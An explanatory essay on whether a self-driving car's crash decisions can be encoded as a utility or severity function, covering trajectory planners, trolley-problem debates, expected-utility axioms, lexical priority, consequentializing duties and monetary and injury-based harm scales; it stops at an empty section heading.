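# Utility functions for crash outcomes: can a self-driving car be given a measure of moral value, and would it match human judgement?

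## What a self-driving car decides when a crash cannot be avoided

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software steers, brakes and accelerates. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) applies an informal test, under which a car does not count as autonomous if anyone inside it, or watching it from a distance, can take the blame for a driving mistake that leads to a crash.

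Cars with various degrees of automation have already killed people. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, lists the early cases. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from a bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona.

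Better sensors can prevent a crash like the Tesla one. The harder case is when a car's sensors and software all work but it still cannot avoid hitting something. Who is hurt, and how badly, then depends on whether it brakes, swerves or does both. One proposal is for programmers to give every possible outcome (a complete description of what happens after a manoeuvre, including injuries) a number for how bad it is. The car would then take the path whose outcome has the lowest number. Before turning to the philosophical question of whether such a number makes moral sense, it helps to know what the car is doing when it "takes a path".

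### How the car picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that makes the choice. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one such planner in enough detail to follow step by step.

The car uses its sensors to estimate where everyone is and how fast they are moving. A neural network then predicts the most likely path of each of the other road users, with less likely positions spread around it in a two-dimensional bell curve. Meanwhile, the planner generates many candidate trajectories for the car, each consisting of a path and the speed along it over the next few seconds. For each trajectory, the planner calculates the risk to every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person.

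The planner then sorts the candidate trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that would lead to a collision or exceed a fixed ceiling on risk cannot be in the top level, but the planner keeps it in case nothing better exists. Within the highest level that contains any trajectories, the planner evaluates a cost function for each one, and the car follows the trajectory with the lowest value. The planner repeats the procedure at the next time step with new data.

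In ordinary driving, this planner's cost function combines risk, progress towards the destination, and comfort. If no valid trajectory remains, only risk counts. The planner still runs the same loop, so it has no separate crash mode with its own moral rules. The designers could not set the ceiling on risk to zero, because a car that accepted no risk of collision would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

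### Why a faultless car can still crash

The transport researcher Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even good sensors and algorithms cannot prevent every crash. The argument uses a concept from robotics, the *inevitable collision state*, which Fraichard and Asama had defined as a state from which every trajectory open to the robot eventually ends in a collision. A car heading for a wall is in such a state once it is too close to avoid the wall by braking or swerving.

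A careful robot checks its planned path for states in which a crash cannot be avoided, and stays out of them. On a public road this check can never be complete, because it depends on what other people do next. The planner relies on a model of how drivers and pedestrians usually behave, so anyone who behaves differently can put the car into such a state without warning.

In Goodall's simplest example, a self-driving car is stopped at a traffic light with queued vehicles on all sides when a truck with a distracted driver approaches from behind. Even if the car detects the truck perfectly and reacts instantly, it has nowhere to go. At most, it can shift slightly to reduce the impact.

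That car has very little to decide. Goodall's other case, which he adapted from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, leaves more room. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus coming the other way suddenly veers into its lane. The car has three options:

- It can veer left and off the bridge. This guarantees a severe crash, but one that involves no other vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles.
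- It can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes at all. The bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and if it stays where it is, the two vehicles strike each other off-centre, which tends to injure people worse than a full frontal impact.

The last option is the only one that might leave everybody unhurt, but it will probably end in a severe crash for both vehicles. The planner has only estimates of what might happen and how likely each result is, along with some measure of how far to trust the sensors. Goodall suggested weighting the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and he thought the severity score was the morally difficult part. Whoever sets that score has to decide whether it should matter if the bus is empty, how many passengers it has, and whether they are children.

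A human driver on the bridge would face the same options with almost no time, a lot of stress and little experience of the car at the limits of its handling. Whatever the driver did, the driver would decide it there and then. Goodall observed that the automated car is different in this respect. It interprets the sensor data on the spot, but the logic that turns the data into a manoeuvre is something programmers wrote "months or years ago". People at a desk have time to think and colleagues to argue with, so the excuses that cover a driver's reflex do not cover their code. (Whether a rule written that early can fit events that are still unfolding is a further question.)

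A car cannot avoid this problem by handing control back to a person. Some partly automated cars let drivers look away as long as they can take over on request. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that allows drivers between 200 and 400 metres to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds. When a bus swerves across the centre line, the driver has less time than that.

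### Two moral theories and a trolley

So somebody has to write the logic, and moral philosophers disagree about what it should contain. *Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. A consequentialist programmer would compare the three options on the bridge by their likely results. Whether the car swerved or stayed in its lane would not matter in itself.

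*Deontology* is the view that morality requires some acts and forbids others, whatever their consequences. A deontologist might hold that a car must never steer into a bystander who was not already in danger, even if that would reduce the number of casualties. Goodall remarked that both theories appeal to engineers, since computers are good at maximising functions and following rules.

The *trolley problem* is the standard illustration of conflicting intuitions. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can pull a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In another version there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot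 presented the first cases of this kind in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name. Nyholm points out that, strictly speaking, the "problem" is to explain why one killing seems permissible and the other does not. In the debate about cars, the phrase is used more loosely for any forced choice between victims.

### Whether such choices ever arise

People who build self-driving cars have mostly replied that their cars will not face this choice. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) reports that Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that year that its cars had met nothing close to a trolley case in millions of automated miles. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) reports a related argument from David Margines of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving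 subsidiary, that automation prevents problems before they occur by removing speeding, exhaustion, distraction and intoxication. David Twohig, who used to work at Waymo, put it more bluntly in August 2026. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (roughly, "self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"), he calls the trolley problem a myth because, he argues, a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent the accident.

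Taken literally, that last claim is false, because the car in Goodall's queue cannot prevent the truck from hitting it. Margines's argument is sound, but it covers only the automated car's own driving, and the driver of the bus can still be drunk. Chatham's record was too short to show much. By Goodall's figures, American vehicles in 2009 travelled about 65 million miles for each vehicle involved in a fatal crash, so a few million miles without a life-and-death dilemma would be expected even if such dilemmas do happen.

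The industry view is harder to dismiss in a weaker form, which holds that some crashes may be unavoidable, and some may kill, without the car ever selecting a victim. Waymo's leadership appears to expect some deaths. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, for sounding too ready to accept them when an interviewer asked whether society would. Expecting deaths does not contradict Twohig's headline.

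Some academics are sceptical too, including two philosophers whose arguments Nyholm reports. Johannes Himmelreich holds that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that when people or vehicles are inside the car's braking distance, and the brakes work, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion by Koopman and colleagues, adds that situations with exactly two possible outcomes, kill A or kill B, are a tiny and improbable subset of those compatible with the sensor data. A good driver who turns into a narrow street slows down in case something appears, and so never reaches the dilemma. Kuipers calls earlier moments like this one "upstream decision points".

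This is good advice and would prevent many crashes, but it probably cannot prevent all of them. On a bridge, for example, a car cannot slow to a crawl for every oncoming bus in case one swerves.

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair take the other side. Their *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) starts from the fact that software makes it possible to decide in advance what should happen in which accident. Once a society can decide this, they think, it has to, and they want citizens rather than manufacturers to do it: "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They accept that real crashes do not have fixed and certain outcomes, but argue that a thought experiment isolates the moral issue, much as a laboratory isolates a physical one. Geoff Keeling, whom Nyholm discusses, makes the same argument by comparison with the ideal gas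 law, which physicists find useful even though it describes no actual gas exactly.

Hölzer (2025) gives the most detailed technical reply, in *Enter Technico*. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, accepts that trolley cases illustrate moral principles but objects to drawing practical recommendations from them. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status. They also cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so they could not always apply a rule about saving the greater number. An evasive manoeuvre adds further uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something unforeseen.

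Hölzer therefore wants braking to be the default, and finds support in UN Regulation R157 on automated lane-keeping systems. R157 allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force unmanageable braking on a vehicle in the target lane.

Under these conditions, the choice on Goodall's bridge is fairly clear. Driving off the edge is less safe than braking, and squeezing past on the right will probably cause a collision with the bus. That leaves braking in the lane and hitting the bus head-on at a lower speed. This may well be the right choice, but it still settles the dilemma, and somebody made it in advance. Hölzer's article leaves open how much harm a car may do to innocent people in the next lane to prevent a probable death in its own, and it recommends braking only until engineers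 can manage the uncertainties better.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "choice". Twohig's denial is most plausible if a choice means singling out a person to die at the moment of the crash. Paulo and Kirchmair mean a political decision that people make years earlier about a type of accident. Engineers usually use the word in a third sense. Roff (2018), in *The Folly of Trolleys*, asks readers to start from the mathematics the cars use, the partially observable Markov decision process. This models a system that never sees the full state of the world and makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In that sense the car chooses all the time, whether or not there is a crash.

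### Risk on an uneventful drive

Those everyday choices also affect who is in danger. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that motion planning distributes risk among road users, at least implicitly. A car that passes close to a cyclist to keep away from oncoming traffic moves some danger from its passengers to the cyclist.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran the same planner with different settings in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. An "egoistic" car minimised only the risk as seen from its own position, while a "collective" car gave equal weight to its own risk and to the risk as others would see it. In one scenario, where the car has to turn left at a T-junction with traffic approaching, the egoistic car goes first and the collective car stops to let another vehicle pass. The collective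 car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than the egoistic one and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The exact percentages depend on the set-up, since the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers assigned by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements.

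## What a utility function over crash outcomes is

A utility function is a rule *u* that gives each possible outcome *x* one real number, *u(x)*, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A planner that weighs its passengers' risk against a cyclist's already needs a number for each harm, because it has to multiply the harm by its probability. The cost function that a planner minimises is the utility function with the sign reversed, so the cost of an outcome is –*u(x)*. The part of the cost that covers crash damage is the severity function, *s(x)*.

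These numbers belong to outcomes, but a car can only choose a trajectory, and one trajectory may end in several different ways. Goodall's probability-weighted sum bridges the gap. Written out, it is:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of outcomes a trajectory could lead to, and P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes that trajectory. The total, f(X), is the trajectory's expected harm, and the car takes the trajectory with the lowest f(X).

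### The bridge in numbers

Goodall gives no figures for the case of the bus that swerves across the bridge, so the ones here are invented to show how the formula works. Finding real ones is a separate problem. Hitting the bus head-on has a harm score of 60, and driving off the bridge has a score of 80. Squeezing past on the right scores 0 if the bus returns to its lane and 150 if it does not.

If the bus has a 50% chance of returning, squeezing past has an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 150 = 75. Hitting the bus has the lowest score, 60, so the car hits the bus.

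Suppose a second team of programmers thinks 150 is too high for the off-centre crash and enters 90 instead. The expected severity of squeezing past is now 0.5 × 90 = 45, so the car squeezes past. The road, the bus and the probabilities are the same, so the change in the severity number alone has changed what the car does.

The severity number does not always matter this much. The table shows the expected severity of squeezing past for three chances that the bus returns to its lane. The car squeezes past whenever this is below 60, the severity of hitting the bus.

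| Chance that the bus returns | Off-centre crash costs 150 | Off-centre crash costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135: hit the bus | 81: hit the bus |
| 50% | 75: hit the bus | 45: squeeze past |
| 70% | 45: squeeze past | 27: squeeze past |

The two teams' cars behave differently only when the chance that the bus returns is between one third and 60%. Goodall describes its return as unlikely, and at a 10% chance both cars hit the bus. A real planner would also repeat the calculation many times a second as the bus moved.

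### Why a ranking is not enough

Both teams rank no crash as best, then hitting the bus, then leaving the bridge, and the off-centre crash as worst. They disagree only about how much worse the off-centre crash is.

A function that records only the order of outcomes is called *ordinal*. Any other set of numbers in the same order would represent that ranking equally well, so an ordinal function is useless for calculating averages. For example, the programmers could replace every cost in the first team's list with its square root. The order stays the same, but hitting the bus now has a cost of about 7.7, and squeezing past has a cost of half of 12.2, or 6.1. The car now makes the opposite choice, although nobody has changed their mind about which outcome is worse.

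To handle risk, the planner needs a *cardinal* function, in which the differences between the numbers show how much worse one outcome is than another. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every number by ten and adding five changes no decision.

The standard way to define the distance between two crashes on a utility scale uses gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. To find out how close Bangkok is to Cardiff, we ask what chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) would be just as good to them as Bangkok for certain. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

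The same method works for the bridge. If the programmers rate the badness of hitting the bus at 60 and that of the off-centre crash at 150, they treat hitting the bus for certain as exactly as bad as a 40% chance of the off-centre crash and a 60% chance of no crash. The second team, with its 90, would put the chance of the off-centre crash at 67%. The 60 is shorthand for which gambles with people's safety the programmers consider acceptable, not an amount of pain or money.

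### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

This method assumes that people judge gambles by their expected utility in the first place. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when that assumption holds. They started with preferences between *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A car's trajectory is a lottery in this sense. They then laid down four conditions, or axioms:

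- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

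The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the preferred of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

People can easily read too much into this powerful result. The theorem turns existing preferences into numbers, and its four axioms require only that those preferences be coherent. A programmer who thinks a scratched bumper is worse than a broken leg can satisfy all four and will get a valid utility function that gives the scratched bumper the lower value.

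The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people could have identical preferences over every lottery while one finds the options wonderful or dreadful and the other finds them all mediocre. Their utility functions therefore cannot show which of them would lose more. A severity function has to compare harm to the passenger with harm to the bus driver, so whoever writes it must get that comparison from something other than the theorem.

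The axioms are also disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Somebody who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little for each swap, and end up holding the original item with less money. Completeness is more doubtful. Someone might reasonably have no answer to whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. A car always ends up doing something, so its behaviour will look complete even if there was no moral judgement behind it.

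The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. They would rather have $2,400 for certain than one ticket drawn from 100, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But they would also rather have 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 than have 34 pay $2,400. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so under independence their preference should not switch. No utility function over the prizes fits both answers, although neither seems foolish. People who care about the difference between "certainly safe" and "almost certainly safe" might judge crashes in the same way.

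### Life before property

Continuity causes the most trouble for cars. Goodall proposed that the first generation of crash software should follow rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as "property damage is preferable to injury". Taken strictly, putting life before property is a case of *lexical priority*, an ordering in which no amount of a lower good outweighs any amount of a higher one, so no number of wrecked cars would be as bad as one death.

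It is hard to assign numbers that make a death worse than any number of wrecked cars. If a wrecked car counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, then 1,001 wrecked cars are worse than a death. Raising the figure for a death to a million only increases the number of wrecks needed to outweigh it. One solution is to count each further wreck half as much as the one before, so that the total approaches 2 but never reaches it, and to count a death as 2. The philosopher Martin Smith discusses this method for headaches in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, and objects that it gives different people's wellbeing different value. The method also fails as soon as there is any risk. A 1% chance of a death would count as 0.02, so the car would accept that chance to avoid wrecking a single vehicle, which counts as 1.

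*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a short proof that no real-valued expected utility can represent an ordering that satisfies an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without it. Suppose the possible outcomes, from best to worst, are no crash, a scratched car and a death. Expected utility requires continuity, which here means that some gamble between no crash and death must be exactly as good as the scratch. But if the chance of death is even one in a trillion, Safety First makes the gamble worse than the scratch. If the chance is zero, the gamble is simply no crash, which is better than the scratch. No gamble between the two is exactly as good as the scratch, so continuity fails.

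Smith shows that treating a death as infinitely bad does not work either. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which carry a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a one-in-100-million chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should choose the last. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have an expected utility of negative infinity and the doctor may pick any of them. A car with this utility function would rate a trajectory that would probably kill a pedestrian the same as one that almost certainly would not.

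A better solution is to use more than one number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, can still be represented by expected utility if each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. The lists are ranked like words in a dictionary, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. If the first entry measures deaths and the second measures lesser harms, the three drugs score (–0.2, 0), (–0.01, 0) and (–0.00000001, 0), and the doctor chooses correctly.

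A car that follows this ordering will never set off. Smith's example is a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive has a tiny chance of killing someone, and staying at home is assumed to have none. Because the ordering compares the risk of death first, it favours staying at home, even if the drive would relieve a thousand friends' headaches. Goodall noticed a similar problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A car that obeyed it might not even shift into gear.

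Even if this car were already on the road, it would be useless in traffic, because it would accept any delay for the slightest reduction in the risk of a death. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same estimated chance of a death, so the second entry would hardly ever affect the car's choice.

In practice we accept continuity rather than lexical priority, even if we do not like how it sounds. Most people say that no chance of winning $10 is worth a risk to their life. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a very small risk of being killed by a car. Anyone who drives to a restaurant likewise accepts a small risk to other people's lives for a minor benefit.

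Smith looks for a way to keep the priority and still allow the drive. One idea, which he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach, is to ignore any risk below some threshold. But any risk can be divided into risks small enough to ignore. Say a pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and a rule allows us to ignore any outcome with less than one chance in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, so we have to take it seriously. But if we list each poisoned pill as its own outcome, each has one chance in ten million and we can ignore all ten. This would be a serious flaw in a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead, because the chance of killing someone in that time is nearly always tiny, and the car could ignore it every time it plans, throughout a year of driving.

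Smith's own answer is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be a special explanation, such as a sudden blackout. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains ten needs no such explanation, so we can't dismiss that risk by dividing it into ever less probable outcomes. The rule would be awkward to program, though, because planners work with probabilities and somebody would have to define "abnormal" for every kind of road.

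The risk ceiling in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a simpler compromise. Staying under the ceiling has a kind of lexical priority, but below it the planner trades risk against other goals at a finite rate. This seems more sensible than ignoring small risks altogether, but it means that "life before property" is no longer absolute and that someone has to choose the ceiling.

### Whether duties fit into the function

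A utility function can account for duties as well as consequences, although a deontologist might object that it assumes only consequences matter. If an outcome is a complete description of what happens, it can include the fact that the car swerved and who was in danger before it did, and the function can assign numbers to those facts too. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a duty. James Dreier described the method in 1993, which is to build whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant into the consequences. Portmore's *Consequentializing* (2009) examines the growing view that this works for any plausible theory.

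Suppose two pedestrians step into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it will hit both, and if it swerves, it will hit one bystander on the pavement. If the utility function subtracts 100 for each casualty, staying in the lane scores −200 and swerving scores −100, so the car swerves. If the function also subtracts 150 for steering into someone who was not already in danger, swerving scores −250 and the car stays in its lane.

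With three pedestrians in the road, however, staying on course has a disvalue of 300, so the car swerves. A finite penalty therefore represents a duty that can be overridden when enough is at stake. Many people think of duties this way, but strict deontologists do not. To represent an absolute ban, Dreier's method uses a lexically prior weight. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes the equivalent for an absolute rule against lying, in which, roughly, each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Under either version, the car again cannot leave the driveway, because every trip carries some chance of ending with a swerve into a bystander.

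Some duties cannot be represented by a utility function. In *Consequentialize This*, the philosopher Campbell Brown (2011) proved that a moral theory is equivalent to maximising a single complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions.

The first is *agent neutrality*, which means that when the options are the same, the right choice does not depend on who is choosing. A rule such as "do not kill, even to stop someone else from killing two people" fails this test, because under it I should prefer the world where you do the killing and you should prefer the world where I do. This may not matter much for cars, since each car could have a function that counts its own violations more heavily than those of other cars. Brown considers such rankings and objects that a theory that fits one of them will fit many, so there is no single "good" that everyone should maximise. That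 is a serious objection for a philosopher defending consequentialism, but a programmer needs only one function that works.

The second condition is that there are no *moral dilemmas*, meaning situations in which every option is wrong. If a car must never hit a pedestrian and every trajectory would hit one, then every trajectory is wrong. A cost function cannot give that result, because at least one trajectory always has the lowest cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson would instead rank the outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than another. Every option is then wrong, but the ranking is no longer transitive, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply and the car has no best trajectory to choose.

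Brown calls the third condition *dominance*. If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second can never become right while the first is still available. Rules that require only a "good enough" result can break this condition. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the wellbeing of the best one. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. Replacing the option worth 120 with one worth 60 lowers the cut-off to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes right too, although neither it nor the option worth 100 has changed. No fixed ranking can reproduce both verdicts. A traffic regulation that allowed any manoeuvre "nearly as safe as the safest" would have the same structure.

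Brown's proof is about outcomes that are certain, and it delivers only a ranking. To get numbers that a planner can multiply by probabilities, a theory also has to satisfy continuity and independence. In *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist ethics, but that other versions fit less easily, so decision theory is not necessarily neutral between moral views.

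Another complaint is that consequentializing is a gimmick. On this view, if breaking a promise makes the world worse, it does so because it is wrong, and not the other way round. The philosopher Seth Lazar need not deny this, because his reasons for consequentializing are practical. He wants to put his duties in a form that decision theory can handle when information is incomplete, as it is for a car. But the complaint points to a practical limit. Consequentializing starts with verdicts about right and wrong and works back to numbers that reproduce them. If nobody has yet decided whether a car may swerve into a parked van with someone asleep inside, the method can't settle the question.

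### Eckersley's case against an exact objective

All of this assumes that a satisfactory ranking exists. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) argues that one may not exist for some high-stakes decisions. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare groups of people who differ in size and wellbeing, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems. Each shows that a few attractive principles cannot all be true.

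The simplest one uses four principles, and we can follow it as a chain of comparisons:

1. Start with a group, Q, whose members all have excellent lives. By the first principle, some group like this is at least as good as any group of people whose lives are barely worth living, however many of them there are. Let D be an enormous group of that second kind.
2. Let B be a group as large as D in which everyone is slightly worse off. If everybody is worse off, B is worse than D.
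3. Let U be an unequal group of the same size as B. A few of its members live even better than the people in Q, and the rest live slightly worse than the people in B. By a principle of aversion to inequality, B is at least as good as U when the badly-off majority is large enough.
4. But U is just Q with everyone made better off and some extra worthwhile lives added. That should not make things worse, so U is at least as good as Q.

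Q is at least as good as D, D is better than B, B is at least as good as U, and U is at least as good as Q. Q would then be better than itself, so any complete and transitive ranking must violate at least one of the principles. This problem arises before any question of probability or units, because the principles together allow no consistent order to put numbers on.

Eckersley anticipates the reply that today's systems make decisions too small for this to matter. He answers that the same tensions already appear in everyday bureaucratic decisions, and that small decisions can add up. Another reply is to let a machine learn its objective from human feedback. But if it learns a complete ranking, that ranking will violate one of the principles like any other, and the people who train the machine will contradict themselves in the same cases. A third reply is to find a better formula for trading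 total wellbeing against average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. According to Eckersley, the theorems apply to such formulas too.

The most direct reply is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the "repugnant" conclusion that a large enough group of people with barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller group of very happy people. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of these conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

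He would rather make the objective uncertain. The system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two links in the chain must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the system could give each comparison a probability of being correct. Every possible ranking breaks at least one link, so the links' probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 100%. In a chain of *n* links, at least one link therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken, which is 25% for the four-link chain above.

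Eckersley says that true trolley problems are a tiny part of what a self-driving car could face and get too much attention. He is concerned with systems such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care. The theorem about Q and D also depends on adding people to the world, which a swerving car does not do. His broader claim is more relevant to a severity function. He conjectures that similar contradictions are likely wherever goals such as wellbeing, freedom and fairness compete. This is plausible, and researchers have already proved some impossibility results about fairness in algorithms.

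Eckersley's remedy is also hard to use in a moving car. The two teams disagreed about whether the off-centre crash should carry a penalty of 150 or 90. If we think they are equally likely to be right, and the bus has a 50% chance of returning to its lane, then squeezing past and hitting the bus are each 50% likely to be the better choice. One of Eckersley's suggested rules is to act only when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise to ask a human, but on the bridge there is no time to ask. His other suggestions include choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, and doing nothing, which here means continuing towards the bus. He admits that none of them is ideal.

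## Putting deaths, injuries and damage on one scale

The two teams of programmers scored the crashes on the bridge at 60, 90 and 150 without giving a unit. Safety regulators use units because they have to decide whether a crash barrier or a new braking rule is worth its cost. Some count in money, some in years of healthy life, and some in grades of injury.

### Money

The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount a group of people would pay for small improvements in safety that prevent, on average, one death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

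The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The 56% increase reflects inflation and higher real incomes, not a judgement that deaths had become worse.

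Economists estimate the figure from choices people already make, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* cites job choices and consumer purchases as private decisions in which people take injury and death into account.

The $14.2 million figure is an exchange rate between money and small risks. Hardly anyone would accept that sum in return for certain death, and the calculation doesn't imply that they should. The rate suits a planner quite well in ordinary driving, because most of the risks the planner compares are also tiny. It is less suitable in a crash, because a car choosing between two people who will each probably die would be applying a rate that economists measured on very small risks to very large ones.

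The Department uses one figure for everybody, whatever their age or income. Another American agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, proposed in 2023 to use twice the adult figure for children. The economist Kip Viscusi commented that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach, as quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026).

An advantage of money is that it can also measure damage to vehicles. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates American trucks and buses, adds up medical and legal costs, emergency services, insurance administration, lost productivity, congestion and property damage, plus a share of the value of a statistical life for each injury. In 2023 dollars, the average large-truck crash costs $49,398 if it injures nobody, $326,810 if it injures someone and $15,230,414 if it kills someone.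 One fatal crash therefore counts for as much as about 308 crashes without injuries, an exchange that a strict rule of life before property forbids.

Some of these costs would have strange effects if a car used them to make decisions. Lost productivity, for example, makes the death of a well-paid surgeon more expensive than the death of a pensioner. This does no harm when a regulator uses average costs, since a new braking rule protects surgeons and pensioners alike. But a car that estimated the cost of each possible victim's death separately would favour people with higher salaries.

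### Healthy years and grades of injury

Health economists often measure health in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one, a year in poor health as a fraction, and death as zero. The harm of a crash is then the number of QALYs its victims lose. Goodall suggested that a safety metric for cars might start from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and in choosing transplant recipients, where hard moral decisions already require a number.

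This scale captures lasting disability much better than a hospital bill does, but it leaves out property, delay and the grief of relatives. It also gives less weight to an old person's death than to a young person's, because the old person has fewer years to lose. By the same arithmetic, saving someone with a chronic illness counts for less than saving someone in full health, which many people find offensive.

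Injury scales describe crash outcomes more directly. American police reports use a five-level scale called KABCO, which runs from "fatal" through "incapacitating", "non-incapacitating" and "possible injury" to "property damage only". Researchers prefer the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, or MAIS, which grades a person from 0 to 6 by their worst injury, so someone with one serious injury gets the same grade as someone with four.

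The grades are an ordinal scale, meaning they only rank injuries by severity, so a planner cannot multiply them by probabilities. If it treated them as quantities, two serious injuries (grade 3) would be as bad as one death (grade 6). FMCSA solves this by giving each grade a fraction of the value of a statistical life. It uses these fractions instead of QALY estimates because its analyses generally rely on that value. The table applies the fractions to the current value of $14.2 million.

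| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Value | Injuries that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million | 1.7 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million | 3.8 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million | 9.5 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $670,000 | 21 |
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 | 333 |

With these fractions, two serious injuries count as about a fifth of a death. Someone who disagrees can choose a different fraction, but putting injuries and deaths on one scale requires one.

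### Predicting the harm

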